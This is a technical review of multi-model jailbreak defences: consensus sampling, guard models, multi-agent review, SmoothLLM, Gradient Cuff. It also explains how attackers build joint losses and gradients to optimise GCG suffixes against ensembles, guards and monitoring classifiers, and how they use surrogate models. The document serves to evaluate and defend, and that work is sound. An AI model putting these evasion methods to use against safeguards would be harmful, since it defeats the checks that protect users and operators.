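| Summary without the ending | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.273 | 0.170 | 0.62 |
| Names the murderer | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.310 | 0.015 | 0.05 |

A plain mixture would pick a model at random and return its answer. It would name the murderer 31% of the time, almost entirely because of model 3, so making models 1 and 2 safer would hardly help. If one of the $k$ models in a mixture always gives a harmful answer, the mixture gives one at least $1/k$ of the time, however safe the other models are.

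Consensus sampling generates the murderer's name just as often but accepts it only 5% of the time, because models 1 and 2 would hardly ever have written it. A single round outputs a given reply with probability equal to the mixture's probability times the chance of acceptance. This product is the average of the two smallest probabilities that the models assign to that reply. Added up over all replies, these averages come to 0.46, which Kalai and colleagues call $Z$. A round therefore fails with probability 0.54, and all three rounds fail with probability $0.54^3$, or 15.7%. Over the three rounds, the system gives a harmless reply 81.5% of the time and names the murderer 2.7% of the time.

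Kalai and colleagues also considered taking the median of the models' probabilities for each response and rescaling the medians to sum to 1. In the example, this method would name the murderer 2.5% of the time and never abstain. They don't know of an efficient way to sample from this distribution when there are too many possible responses to list, as with real text.

#### The guarantee

Let $U$ be any set of harmful responses. Each model has a risk, the probability that its response falls in $U$, and $p_{(i)}(U)$ is the $i$-th smallest of these risks. The risk $q(U)$ of the whole system then satisfies

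$$q(U) \le R \cdot \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(U)$$

The system's risk is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models. For any single response, the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities can't exceed the average probability that the $s$ safest models assign to it, because those models are one possible choice of $s$ models. Summing over all harmful responses shows that the risk of one round is at most the average risk of the $s$ safest models, and there are at most $R$ rounds. In the example, the two safest models have risks of 1% and 2%, so the bound is $3 \times 1.5\%$, or 4.5%, compared with an actual risk of 2.7%.

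The bound holds for each prompt separately and for every choice of $U$, so nobody has to define "harmful" in advance or know which models are safe. The other $k - s$ models can behave in any way, but they can pass on at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits of hidden information per response, which is 2 bits for three rounds.

#### Overlap and abstention

The bound alone doesn't make the system useful, since a system that always abstains has no risk. How often consensus sampling answers depends on the overlap among the safe models. For a set $S$ of safe models, the overlap is

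$$\Delta(S) = \sum_{y} \min_{i \in S} p_i(y)$$

For models 1 and 2 this is $0.50 + 0.29 + 0.01 = 0.80$. Kalai and colleagues prove that when more than half of the models are safe, the chance of abstaining is at most $(1 - \Delta(S)/s)^R$. In the example, this bound is 22% and the actual chance is 15.7%.

Real responses have far more possible wordings. Suppose model 1 always writes "Sorry, I can't give away the ending", model 2 always writes "No spoilers, I'm afraid", and model 3 writes something else. Both safe models refuse, but the system abstains every time because their overlap is zero. In long responses, small differences in phrasing or punctuation can accumulate until the overlap is tiny. Vyas and colleagues, whose work on copyright protection (2023) inspired the method, found very little overlap even between language models trained in the same way. More rounds reduce abstention, but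 the bound on risk grows in proportion to $R$.

Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap where answers are short or tightly specified, such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas. For longer answers, they suggest having a small trusted model write the response with hints from larger models. Their own test of the method on a real model used images. Two sources produced ordinary pictures and a third hid a fictitious card number in every picture, so a plain mixture would return a compromised picture a third of the time. In 30 trials at each setting from one to four rounds, consensus sampling returned no compromised pictures (the 95% confidence interval extends to 12%). It abstained in 37% of trials with one round and in none with four. The two ordinary sources were the same image model, so their overlap was complete, and the method would abstain more often with independently trained models.

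### Reliable Consensus Sampling

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant, Reliable Consensus Sampling, that never abstains. It runs the same $R$ rounds but keeps every rejected response. If all rounds fail, a "trace phase" picks one of these responses. The system shortlists up to $s$ rejected responses with the highest chances of acceptance. For each, it adds up the $k - s$ largest probabilities that the models gave it, then returns the response with the highest total.

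The trace phase can undo the protection. Suppose the bookshop's three rounds have rejected one refusal and two replies that name the murderer, so the shortlist contains both kinds of reply. With $k - s = 1$, each reply's total is its largest probability, which is 0.70 for the refusal and 0.90 for the murderer's name. The system therefore names the murderer, and the 0.90 comes from model 3, which the attacker controls. At least two of the three rejected replies name the murderer in 57% of the cases that reach the trace phase, and this alone raises the system's total risk from 2.7% to 11.7%.

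The paper accounts for this by adding a term to the original bound: the probability $(1-Z)^R$ of reaching the trace phase times the chance that this phase returns something harmful. It treats the added term as negligible because the term shrinks as $R$ grows. But the term shrinks quickly only if $Z$ is reasonably large, and $Z$ is small when the models overlap little. With $Z = 0.001$ and nine rounds, the system would reach the trace phase 99% of the time.

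In the experiments, the researchers built the safe models' probabilities from the outputs of three Qwen models on harmful requests and simulated the unsafe models by altering these probabilities. They counted a response as safe if a safe model had generated it, regardless of its content. The table gives the results in percent, and its last column is 100 minus the sum of the two reported figures.

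| Setting | Method | Response from a safe model | Abstained | Response from an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority of unsafe models | Consensus sampling | 20.39 | 71.79 | 7.82 |
| Minority of unsafe models | Reliable variant | 82.88 | 0 | 17.12 |
| Unsafe models collude | Consensus sampling | 1.45 | 82.95 | 15.60 |
| Unsafe models collude | Reliable variant | 67.90 | 0 | 32.10 |

The paper concludes that the variant is much safer than ordinary consensus sampling, at about the same latency. This is true of the responses that users receive. Under collusion, 67.9% of the variant's responses came from safe models, compared with 8.5% for ordinary consensus sampling. But the paper's measure counts abstentions as safety failures, although they harm nobody. With the variant, the share of requests answered by an unsafe model roughly doubled in both settings. An operator who can tolerate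 abstentions would have good reason to prefer ordinary consensus sampling.

### When most of the models fail together

Both methods assume that at least $s$ models remain safe on a given input. A suffix that jailbreaks more than $k - s$ of them violates this assumption. Suppose the bookshop user's suffix now also works on model 2, which names the murderer with probability 0.80 and gives each harmless reply with probability 0.10. The two smallest probabilities for the murderer's name are then 0.01 and 0.80. Over three rounds, consensus sampling names the murderer 67% of the time, compared with 57% for a plain mixture. It does worse because it favours replies that several models are likely to give, and most of the models are now likely to give the harmful one.

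Setting $s = 1$ would keep the risk at 2.7%, because model 1 alone could block the name. The system would then abstain 70% of the time, even if the suffix affected only model 3.

Kalai and colleagues expect their method to work better against backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model during training) than against jailbreaks. An adversary would have to plant the same backdoor in more than $k - s$ models, whereas some jailbreaks already work on many models regardless of who trained them. They conclude that the method could stop jailbreaks only if the individual models became safer first.

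Even a jailbreak that works on every model doesn't guarantee a harmful output. Consensus sampling compares complete responses, and two jailbroken models may comply in different words. Each then assigns the other's answer a very low probability, and the system abstains. A GCG attack that only makes every model begin its response the same way could therefore fail. But the low overlap that blocks harmful answers would also block many harmless ones. Training the models to use similar wording would reduce this problem, but it would also make them more likely to agree on harmful text.

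How much protection several models give depends on how often they fail on the same input, not just on how often each one fails. If each of three models fails on 10% of attack prompts and the failures are independent, at least two models fail on 2.8% of the prompts. If all three fail on the same prompts, that figure rises to 10%.

Evaluators could run every attack prompt on all the models and report how often more than $k - s$ of them fail together. They would need to include prompts optimised against all the models at once, since an attacker looks for inputs that make the models fail together. Comparing models that share a base model or training data with models that don't would also help. For consensus sampling, evaluators should measure how much the harmful responses overlap, because the method abstains when the models comply with a harmful request in different words.

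### Random choice among models

Experiments on image classifiers show how much the choice of inputs can matter for these defences. In *'What's in the box?!'*, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021) trained sets of three to eight classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. The training penalised each model when a change to a picture that fooled another model in the set also increased its own error. They planned to give each customer or device one model at random, so that an attacker who broke one model would learn little about the others.

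With four models, the defence worked well against an attacker who had only one of them. When pictures were altered to fool one model completely, the other three still classified between 88.8% and 95.8% of them correctly. Attacks built using three of the models also rarely fooled the fourth, which classified 96.9% and 98.4% of the altered pictures correctly in the two reported cases. But when an attacker who had all four models optimised against the average of their outputs, accuracy fell to 0.1% or less on every model. The low transfer between models hadn't revealed that a single input could fool all four, because attacks on one model at a time didn't find such inputs.

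The defence adds little computation at run time because each copy runs only one model. Accuracy on unaltered pictures, the closest measure here to over-refusal, was 94.0% with four models and 94.1% with an ordinary classifier. Most of the extra computation is in training, which became unstable when the researchers tried to apply all the penalties to more than five models at once.

These results don't carry over directly to language models, where an attacker swaps tokens and can often retry. If a chat system drew one of four models at random for each query, a suffix that worked on only one of them would succeed 25% of the time and have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. Assigning each user a fixed model stops retries from helping, but the suffix then works every time for about a quarter of users. Drawing at random for each query also breaks requirement 5, but an attacker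 with all the weights can get around this by evaluating every candidate on every model.

### Guard models

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, distinguishes pre-filters, which screen the user's input before the main model receives it, from post-filters, which check or rewrite the finished response. A pre-filter reads the suffix directly, so the suffix must both jailbreak the main model and pass as harmless. If a post-filter reads only the response, the attacker can influence it only through the main model's output, so no gradient from the verdict reaches the suffix (requirement 2).

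AutoDefense (2024) is a post-filter in which several agents analyse the intent behind a response and judge whether it is acceptable before the system releases it. Hu and Hooi (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, tested AutoDefense against four attacks that disguise a request, for example as code or a story. On Qwen2.5-7B, the attacks had a judged ASR of 14.6% to 57.0% without a defence and 8.3% to 18.3% with AutoDefense.

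The extra protection slows responses. According to Hu and Hooi, AutoDefense has about the same overhead as their own system, which makes 3.07 times as many model calls as an undefended model and takes 1.43 times as long to answer. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 71.8% to 67.5% on Qwen2.5-7B but did not change on Llama-3.1-8B. GSM8K is a poor test of over-refusal, however, because few maths problems sound dangerous. A guard could score well on it while blocking many legitimate questions about medicines or computer security.

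### Multi-agent review

Hu and Hooi's own system uses four agents and a stored set of rules. The first agent labels the kind of disguise a request uses, if any, and retrieves up to two matching rules. The second decides whether to refuse firmly, refuse softly or allow the request, and the third writes the response. The fourth rates the response for harm from 1 to 10 and adds a rule if the rating is 7 or higher. The new rule describes the disguise but not the topic, so it also covers other requests in the same disguise.

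The fourth agent doesn't block anything. The system returns the response even if the rating is high, and the new rule protects only against later attempts. The memory starts empty, so the first few attacks of each kind may succeed. Hu and Hooi include these attacks in their success rates. On Qwen2.5-7B, the judged ASR fell to between 0.4% and 3.5% for the four attacks. In a test on a Gemini model, the ASR was close to zero after the first batch of 20 prompts.

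Benchmark accuracy stayed within about two points of the undefended model's. Hu and Hooi also report that the system did not refuse more harmless requests as its memory grew, although they concede that mistakes by the classifier and the judge can occasionally cause over-refusal.

All four agents run on the same underlying model, so the system is a multi-model defence only in a loose sense. An attacker who has the weights has only one tokenizer to deal with, and a suffix that disrupts the model in one role may well disrupt it in another. However, the agents pass labels and decisions to each other as text, which breaks requirement 2. The reported figures are little evidence of how the defence handles optimised suffixes, because none of the four attacks optimises tokens with gradients. All four use recognisable disguises that a rule can describe in a sentence. Hu and Hooi also tested an adaptive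 attack that combined several disguises to avoid triggering the rules, and they report that the defence held up.

### Does combining defences help?

An operator can also stack several defences around a single model. In *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 13 individual defences and 15 combinations, mainly on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, a model that accepts both text and images. They measured how many harmful queries each defence stopped and how many harmless ones the model still answered. The defences included safety reminders in the system prompt, fine-tuning, SafeDecoding and query rewriting, but not external guards.

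Most combinations stopped more harmful queries than their parts did. The table shows some results for the smaller model on MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful queries with images.

| Defence | Harmful queries stopped | Harmless queries answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 98% |
| Example refusals in the prompt | 15% | 97% |
| Safety fine-tuning | 20% | 95% |
| Example refusals and fine-tuning | 60% | 90% |
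| Image caption and safety reminder, image removed | 96% | 25% |

Together, the example refusals and the fine-tuning stopped 60% of the harmful queries. They would have stopped about 32% if they had worked independently, so each seems to have made the other more effective. Combining similar defences helped much less. Two methods of rewriting the query stopped 9% and 7% on their own and 9% together.

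Long and colleagues explain the pattern by separating two effects. Some defences make the model more likely to refuse any query, while others help it tell harmful queries from harmless ones. Combining defences that encourage refusal improves safety but can make the model much less useful. On MOSSBench, which contains harmless queries that look suspicious, combining example refusals with fine-tuning reduced the share of these queries answered from 97% to 77%. Adding query rewriting to a reminder sometimes gave a better balance, but it could also leave the model refusing most harmless requests, as the last row of the table shows.

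The study measured these gains on fixed sets of harmful queries that nobody had optimised against the combined defences. All the layers also protect the same model, so the results can't show whether separate models would fail on different inputs.

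## Computing one gradient through several models

To optimise a suffix against several models or defences at once, an attacker needs one loss for the whole system and, for GCG, the gradient of that loss with respect to the suffix. Some papers proposing defences argue that no such gradient exists. This is sometimes true, but in other cases the gradient exists and nobody has written it down, or the exact gradient is useless but a close substitute would work.

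Four obstacles can stand in the way, and a single defence may contain several of them.

| Obstacle | Example | Is there a gradient? | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several losses | A main model and a guard | Yes, once the losses form one number | A joint loss |
| A yes-or-no gate | A verdict at a threshold of 0.5 | Yes, but it is zero almost everywhere | Use the score behind the verdict |
| Randomness | Random changes to the prompt | Yes, for the average over many draws | Average the gradients of several draws |
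| Different tokenizers | Llama 2 and Qwen | One for each model, in tables that don't match | Add the losses and not the gradients |

An attacker who can compute the loss but not its gradient loses only GCG's shortlist and keeps the rest of the method.

### Several losses

Suppose the bookshop runs two models, and a suffix gives the target opening a probability of 0.9 under model 1 and 0.001 under model 2. The attacker can average the probabilities and take the loss of the result, or take each model's loss and average those:

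$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}} = -\log \frac{p_1 + p_2}{2} \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}} = \frac{-\log p_1 - \log p_2}{2}$$

Both forms come from attacks on groups of image classifiers. Dong, Liao and colleagues compared them in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2018), along with a third form that averages the logits. For the bookshop's suffix, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}}$ is 0.80 and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}}$ is 3.51.

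The loss of the averaged probability, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}}$, is never greater than the average of the two models' losses, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}}$. The curve of $-\log p$ bends upwards, so a straight line between two points on it lies above the curve. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}}$ is the midpoint of that line, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}}$ is the point on the curve directly below. The two are equal only if both models give the opening the same probability.

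For the attacker, the gradients matter more than the values:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}} = -\sum_i \frac{p_i}{p_1 + p_2}\,\nabla \log p_i \qquad\qquad \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}} = -\sum_i \frac{1}{2}\,\nabla \log p_i$$

In $\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}}$, each model's weight is its share of the total probability. Model 1 gets 99.9% of the weight and model 2, which still resists, gets 0.1%. In $\mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}}$ each model gets half. The two losses can therefore prefer different swaps:

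| Suffix | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}}$ | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.797 | 3.507 |
| Slightly better on model 1 | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.743 | 3.480 |
| Twice as good on model 2 | 0.90 | 0.002 | 0.796 | 3.160 |

GCG with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}}$ would pick the suffix in the middle row and keep optimizing against a model it has already broken. With $\mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}}$, it would pick the suffix in the bottom row. The weighting reverses when the attacker wants to lower a probability, such as that of an image's correct label. The model that resists the attack then has the highest probability, so it dominates $\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}}$ as well.

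The right form depends on how the system combines its models. If it averages their next-token probabilities and decodes from the result, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}}$ is the exact loss at each token, and the attacker may not need model 2. If both models have to comply, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}}$ is the better choice.

Consensus sampling fits neither form. In the example with three models, one round outputs the murderer's name with probability 0.015, the average of the two smallest probabilities (0.01 and 0.02). The matching loss is $-\log 0.015 = 4.20$. It has a nonzero gradient with respect to models 1 and 2 but not model 3, because raising model 3's probability from 0.90 to 1 would not change the average. This joint loss is easy to write down but hard to use with GCG, because it applies to a complete response and GCG's target is only the opening of one.

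Attackers can also adjust the weight on each model's loss during the attack. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, add up the losses of several models and keep shifting weight towards the models that the current suffix has not yet jailbroken.

The objectives in a joint loss need not all be jailbreaks, and the attacker may even want the models to disagree. In standard speculative decoding, the system keeps a token from the draft model with a probability equal to the overlap between the draft distribution $q$ and the target distribution $p$:

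$$\beta = \sum_v \min\bigl(p(v), q(v)\bigr)$$

If the draft model writes four tokens ahead and $\beta$ is 0.8 at every position, each check by the target model yields 3.4 tokens on average. A suffix that lowered $\beta$ to 0.3 would reduce this to 1.4 tokens. The distribution of the answers would stay the same, but the service would need more than twice as many runs of the target model. An attacker with both sets of weights could use $\beta$ as the loss, since it has a derivative wherever $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ differ. The two models normally share a tokenizer, so the attacker can add their gradients.

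### Yes-or-no gates

A guard adds a second objective to the attack, and often a gate. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the same situation for image classifiers. Detectors of manipulated pictures worked when the attacker didn't know about them or the attack was weak. Otherwise, the attacker could fool both the detector and the classifier with the same picture.

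Suppose the bookshop's guard blocks every prompt that scores 0.5 or more, and the current suffix scores 0.9. A swap that lowers the score to 0.7 doesn't change the verdict, so a loss built on the verdict shows no progress. The score $s$ itself does show it:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{opening}) - \lambda \log(1 - s)$$

This swap lowers the unweighted second term from 2.30 to 1.20, leaving out $\lambda$, which sets how much the guard counts. The unweighted term falls to 0.51 once the score reaches 0.4 and the prompt gets through. Derya and Sunar's attack on JBShield worked broadly this way.

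*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) described a more general technique for image classifiers. The attacker runs the real defence, including the gate, in the forward pass, but replaces the gate's derivative in the backward pass with that of a similar smooth function. The resulting gradient is inexact but often points in a useful direction. GCG should tolerate this error fairly well because it uses the gradient only to shortlist candidates.

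Smoothing the threshold doesn't help against a post-filter that reads only the finished response, because a fixed target text gets the same score whatever the suffix is. But if the main model samples its answers, the probability of success still has a gradient. Let $G(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ is harmful and the guard allows it, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\nabla \sum_y p(y \mid q, a)\,G(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\bigl[\,G(y)\,\nabla \log p(y \mid q, a)\,\bigr]$$

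No derivative of $G$ appears, because the suffix changes only how probable each response is. This identity is known as REINFORCE, and *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* takes its name from it. Estimating the gradient this way can take many samples. If one response in 1,000 is harmful and gets past the guard, a sample of 100 responses contains one only about 10% of the time. Otherwise, the estimated gradient is exactly zero.

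### Randomness and SmoothLLM

If a defence makes a random draw $r$ that doesn't depend on the suffix, the gradient of the average loss is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_a\, \mathbb{E}_r\bigl[\mathcal{L}(a; r)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_r\bigl[\nabla_a \mathcal{L}(a; r)\bigr]$$

Athalye and colleagues attacked randomised image defences by drawing $r$ several times, computing a gradient for each draw and averaging the gradients. If a system picks one of four models at random, one gradient from each model gives the exact average. Random changes to a prompt have too many possible draws for this, so the attacker has to sample. A success rate estimated at 50% from ten draws has a standard error of 16 percentage points, which would hide most differences between candidates. Using the same ten draws for every candidate in a step makes the comparison fairer.

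SmoothLLM is a defence of this kind, and Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) argued explicitly in *SmoothLLM* that GCG could not attack it. They had found that randomly changing 10% of the characters in a GCG suffix could bring the ASR below 1%. SmoothLLM therefore makes $N$ copies of the incoming prompt, randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each copy, and has the model answer every copy. It judges whether each answer is a jailbreak, takes a majority vote and returns one of the answers in the majority.

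With random character swaps and more than six copies, GCG's ASR fell from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. The system makes $N$ queries for every prompt, and garbling the prompts also worsens the answers. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed.

According to a proposition in the paper's appendix, GCG can't attack SmoothLLM adaptively because SmoothLLM is not a differentiable function of its input. The proof relies on the random sampling and the vote. However, the test for a jailbreak isn't differentiable on an undefended model either, as noted in the same appendix. GCG gets round this by optimising the probability of a target opening instead, so a non-differentiable outcome isn't enough to stop it.

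The vote doesn't stop the attacker from measuring progress either, at least on average. With ten copies, a jailbreak needs six votes. If the suffix works on each copy with probability 0.3, it wins the vote 5% of the time, compared with 38% at 0.5 and 85% at 0.7. The attacker can therefore ignore the vote and try to raise the success rate on a single altered copy.

Robey and colleagues considered doing this by averaging the target loss over the altered copies. But changing one character can change the number of tokens. For example, a tokenizer may have one token for "teapot" but need three for "texpot". A suffix of 20 tokens may become 23 in one copy and 26 in another, so the gradient tables have different numbers of rows. Their attempt to add the tables failed within a few iterations.

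That makes it hard to add the gradients, but the average loss is still easy to compute. With ten copies and 512 candidates, one step takes 5,120 forward evaluations, ten times the usual number. For the shortlist, an attacker could use the gradient for the unaltered suffix, which is a rough guide but probably better than none.

Robey and colleagues optimised against a stand-in for SmoothLLM that replaces random tokens of the suffix instead of random characters, so every copy has the same number of tokens and their gradients can be added. The resulting suffixes did no better against SmoothLLM itself than ordinary GCG suffixes.

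SmoothLLM changes characters, which often splits a token into several unfamiliar pieces, whereas the stand-in swaps one whole token for another. SmoothLLM also alters the request, which the stand-in leaves intact. The experiment therefore shows that suffixes trained to survive token replacement don't survive changes to characters. It gives little evidence about whether suffixes trained on SmoothLLM's own changes would survive them, because the study didn't produce any.

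### Gradient Cuff and a joint loss that did not converge

A joint loss can be correct and differentiable but still too hard to minimise. *Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) describes a detector that also relies on the fragility of jailbreaks. The model first answers the prompt ten times, and the system blocks the prompt if more than half of the answers are refusals. Otherwise, the system adds a small random vector to the embedding of every token, collects ten more answers, and repeats this with nine other random vectors. It uses the changes in the share of answers that comply to estimate the gradient of that share. It blocks the prompt if the gradient's length exceeds a threshold, which the operator sets so that the system refuses about 5% of harmless prompts.

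The detector uses a phrase list to identify refusals, so it can't compute the exact gradient and instead estimates it from outputs alone. It can do this because a system with a yes-or-no step can still have a measurable gradient.

To evade the detector, a prompt has to work about equally well with and without the noise. Hu and colleagues built this requirement into GCG with a joint loss, which adds the target loss on noisy copies of the prompt to the loss on the original. They add the noise to the embeddings, not the text, so the token counts stay the same and the gradients can be summed. But the suffix also has to jailbreak the model on every noisy copy, and they report that the search had much more difficulty converging.

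| Model | Detection threshold | Median gradient length, GCG | Median gradient length, adaptive GCG | Refused, GCG | Refused, adaptive GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 429 | 1,013 | 930 | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 131 | 876 | 636 | 89.2% | 88.0% |

The joint loss lowered the gradient norm but left it far above the threshold. The figure of 1,013 is probably close to the maximum, because the estimator should give that value if the model always complies with the original prompt and always refuses the noisy copies, assuming embeddings of 4,096 numbers and an average over the ten random vectors. On that scale, the threshold for Vicuna corresponds to a drop of about 13 percentage points in the share of compliant answers under noise, and the median adaptive suffix corresponds to a drop of about 63.

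The search behind these figures stopped well short of its goal, and it is unclear how much further it would have got with a longer run or a gradual increase in noise. PAIR uses no gradients; instead, a second language model rewrites the prompt in response to the target's answers. An adaptive version did much better on Vicuna, cutting the refusal rate from 69.4% to 35.6%, but made no difference on Llama 2. Prompts that pass the detector on Vicuna are therefore not rare, but PAIR's prompts are ordinary sentences, and a short suffix of arbitrary tokens may not be able to do the same.

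### Different tokenizers

Suppose that models A and B have different tokenizers, with vocabularies invented for this example, and that the suffix is the harmless string "sunflowerpot". A's tokenizer splits it into three tokens and B's into two. The attacker swaps one of A's tokens at a time.

| String | Model A's tokens | Model B's tokens | Change for model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| sunflowerpot | sun, flower, pot | sunflower, pot | (start) |
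| sunflowerbed | sun, flower, bed | sunflower, bed | One token |
| wallflowerpot | wall, flower, pot | wall, flowerpot | Both tokens |
| elderflowerpot | elder, flower, pot | el, der, flowerpot | Two tokens become three |

Each of the three swaps has its own entry in A's gradient table. B's table, computed for "sunflower, pot", has a single entry only for the change to "bed". The swap from "sun" to "wall" moves the boundary between B's tokens, so "pot" becomes "flowerpot" although the attacker didn't change it. The attacker could estimate the effect of this swap on B by adding two entries from B's table. The swap to "elder" gives B three tokens, but its table has only two rows.

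B's loss on each new string is still easy to compute. The attacker converts the candidate to text, tokenises it separately for each model and adds up the losses, which takes one forward pass per model for each candidate. Only B's contribution to the shortlist is missing, and the attacker can take the shortlist from A alone or draw some candidates from each model's own table. RAILS, a method by Nurlanov and colleagues, adds up losses in the same way but uses no gradients.

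They also measured how far real vocabularies overlap. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens and Qwen about 152,000. Of Llama 2's tokens, 60% are also in Qwen's vocabulary, while only 11% of Qwen's are in Llama 2's. The average over all pairs of the six tokenizers in the comparison was 49%. (Both percentages for Llama 2 and Qwen should describe the same set of shared tokens, but they work out at about 19,200 and 16,700, so the matching can't have been quite symmetric.)

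These percentages do not reliably predict how much trouble a particular suffix will cause. B's vocabulary may contain both "flower" and "pot", but its tokenizer still encodes "flowerpot" as one token. But a suffix may also consist mostly of common words that many tokenizers split the same way. When Nurlanov and colleagues retokenised their finished suffixes for other models, an average of 84% of tokens matched for suffixes optimised on several models, and 81% for those optimised on one. A suffix that was 20 tokens long for Llama 2 was about 21 tokens long for Qwen.

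Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found a much larger mismatch between the tokenizers of DeBERTa, a small model often used as a classifier, and Llama Guard, a guard model built on Llama. Sequences of 20 random DeBERTa tokens became about 35 Llama Guard tokens, a ratio of 1.73. Random tokens rarely form words, so this may well be close to a worst case. Leong suggests that such fragmentation makes joint attacks harder but did not test this. In the same study, none of 50 suffixes that fooled DeBERTa fooled Llama Guard, but the models also differ in size, design and training, so this result can't show whether fragmentation makes joint attacks harder.

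### A joint attack on two classifiers

Leong also ran a joint attack under easier conditions. The defence used a safety classifier and a second classifier as a monitor, and raised an alarm if the first rated a prompt as safe and the second didn't. Both were checkpoints of the same DeBERTa model, so they shared a tokenizer. The attacker had both sets of weights and used GCG to minimise the average of the two losses.

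After 50 steps with 256 candidates each, both classifiers rated 11 of 20 prompts as safe, or 55% (95% confidence interval 34% to 74%). That figure overstates the attack's success, because the first classifier had already rated seven of the 20 prompts as safe before the attack, including five of the 11 successes. The attack succeeded on six of the 13 prompts that both classifiers had initially rated as unsafe, or 46%. With so few prompts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 71%.

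The attack may also have been weaker than it should have been. When two models share a tokenizer but have different embeddings, the joint entry for token $v$ at position $i$ is

$$g_{i,v} = \nabla_{e_i^A}\mathcal{L}_A^{\top} w_v^A + \nabla_{e_i^B}\mathcal{L}_B^{\top} w_v^B$$

Each model's gradient has to be multiplied by that model's own token embeddings, but Leong's code multiplied both gradients by the same embedding table. He states that this gives the wrong joint gradient if the embeddings differ, and that the failures may therefore understate what a correct attack could achieve. The two versions came from one training run, so their embeddings may have been similar and the error small, but he did not measure it. The error did not affect the exact losses used to choose among the candidates. The search was also short, with 12,800 evaluations compared with 256,000 in a standard GCG run.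 When Leong extended it to 200 steps for the first ten prompts, the attack still failed on the same three.

In another experiment, the joint loss itself got in the attacker's way. This time the attacker wanted to lower the first classifier's score $f_A$ (its estimated probability that the prompt is unsafe) while keeping it close to the monitor's score $f_B$:

$$\mathcal{L} = f_A + \lambda\,(f_B - f_A)^2$$

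Leong set $\lambda = 2$. Suppose the monitor is certain that the prompt is unsafe and none of the available swaps changes this, so $f_B$ stays at 1. The loss then depends only on $f_A$:

| $f_A$ | Verdict of the first classifier | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Unsafe | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | Unsafe | 0.875 |
| 0.50 | Unsafe (at the threshold) | 1.00 |
| 0.40 | Safe | 1.12 |

The loss is lowest at 0.75, where the first classifier still blocks the prompt. Below that point, the penalty for disagreement grows faster than $f_A$ falls, so the loss rises. In general, the search stalls when the gap between the scores reaches $1/(2\lambda)$.

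The first classifier still blocked 14 of 20 prompts after this attack, and in nine of those cases its final score was between 0.745 and 0.758. On a second pair of versions it blocked three of ten, and all three attacks also stalled at a gap of about 0.25. When Leong varied $\lambda$ on 20 new prompts, the share blocked rose from 25% at $\lambda = 0.5$ to 60% at $\lambda = 8$. The classifiers were the same throughout, so most of that difference in apparent robustness came from the attacker's choice of $\lambda$.

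## Surrogate models and transferred attacks

A joint loss can include only the models whose losses the attacker can compute, and many deployed systems keep at least one component private. For example, the main model may be open while the guard runs on the operator's servers and returns only a verdict. The attacker can then optimize the suffix against a surrogate, a model they can inspect, in place of the private one. Applying the finished suffix unchanged to the real target is called a transfer attack.

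Evaluators also run transfer attacks, sometimes without calling them that. For example, the test that gave GCG an ASR of 4% against SafeDecoding was a transfer attack, because the suffixes were generated using only the base model.

### Three ways to use a surrogate

A suffix $a$ has loss $\mathcal{L}_S(a)$ on the surrogate and $\mathcal{L}_T(a)$ on the target. In the simplest attack, the attacker minimises $\mathcal{L}_S$ and hopes that $\mathcal{L}_T$ falls as well. The surrogate can be a component of the system under attack. For example, an attacker may optimise on the main model and hope that the guard lets the result through.

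An attacker can also minimise the average loss over several open models and use the resulting suffix against a target that isn't among them. A token swap that exploits a quirk of one model does little to lower the loss on the others, so minimising the average favours swaps that exploit weaknesses the models share, which the target may also have.

The surrogate can also have a smaller role, guiding the search while the attacker keeps querying the target. In *PAL* (2024), the attacker uses the surrogate's gradient to shortlist candidate suffixes, then chooses among them by their loss on the target. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) also combines a surrogate with queries to the target. Strictly speaking, these are not transfer attacks, because the attacker selects the final suffix on the target itself.

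Suppose the bookshop's model is private, but the attacker has a similar open model to use as a surrogate. The attacker uses the surrogate's gradient to shortlist swaps A, B and C, but not D. All the losses in this example are invented.

| Suffix | Loss on the surrogate | Loss on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| A | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| C | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| D (not shortlisted) | 2.3 | 1.4 |

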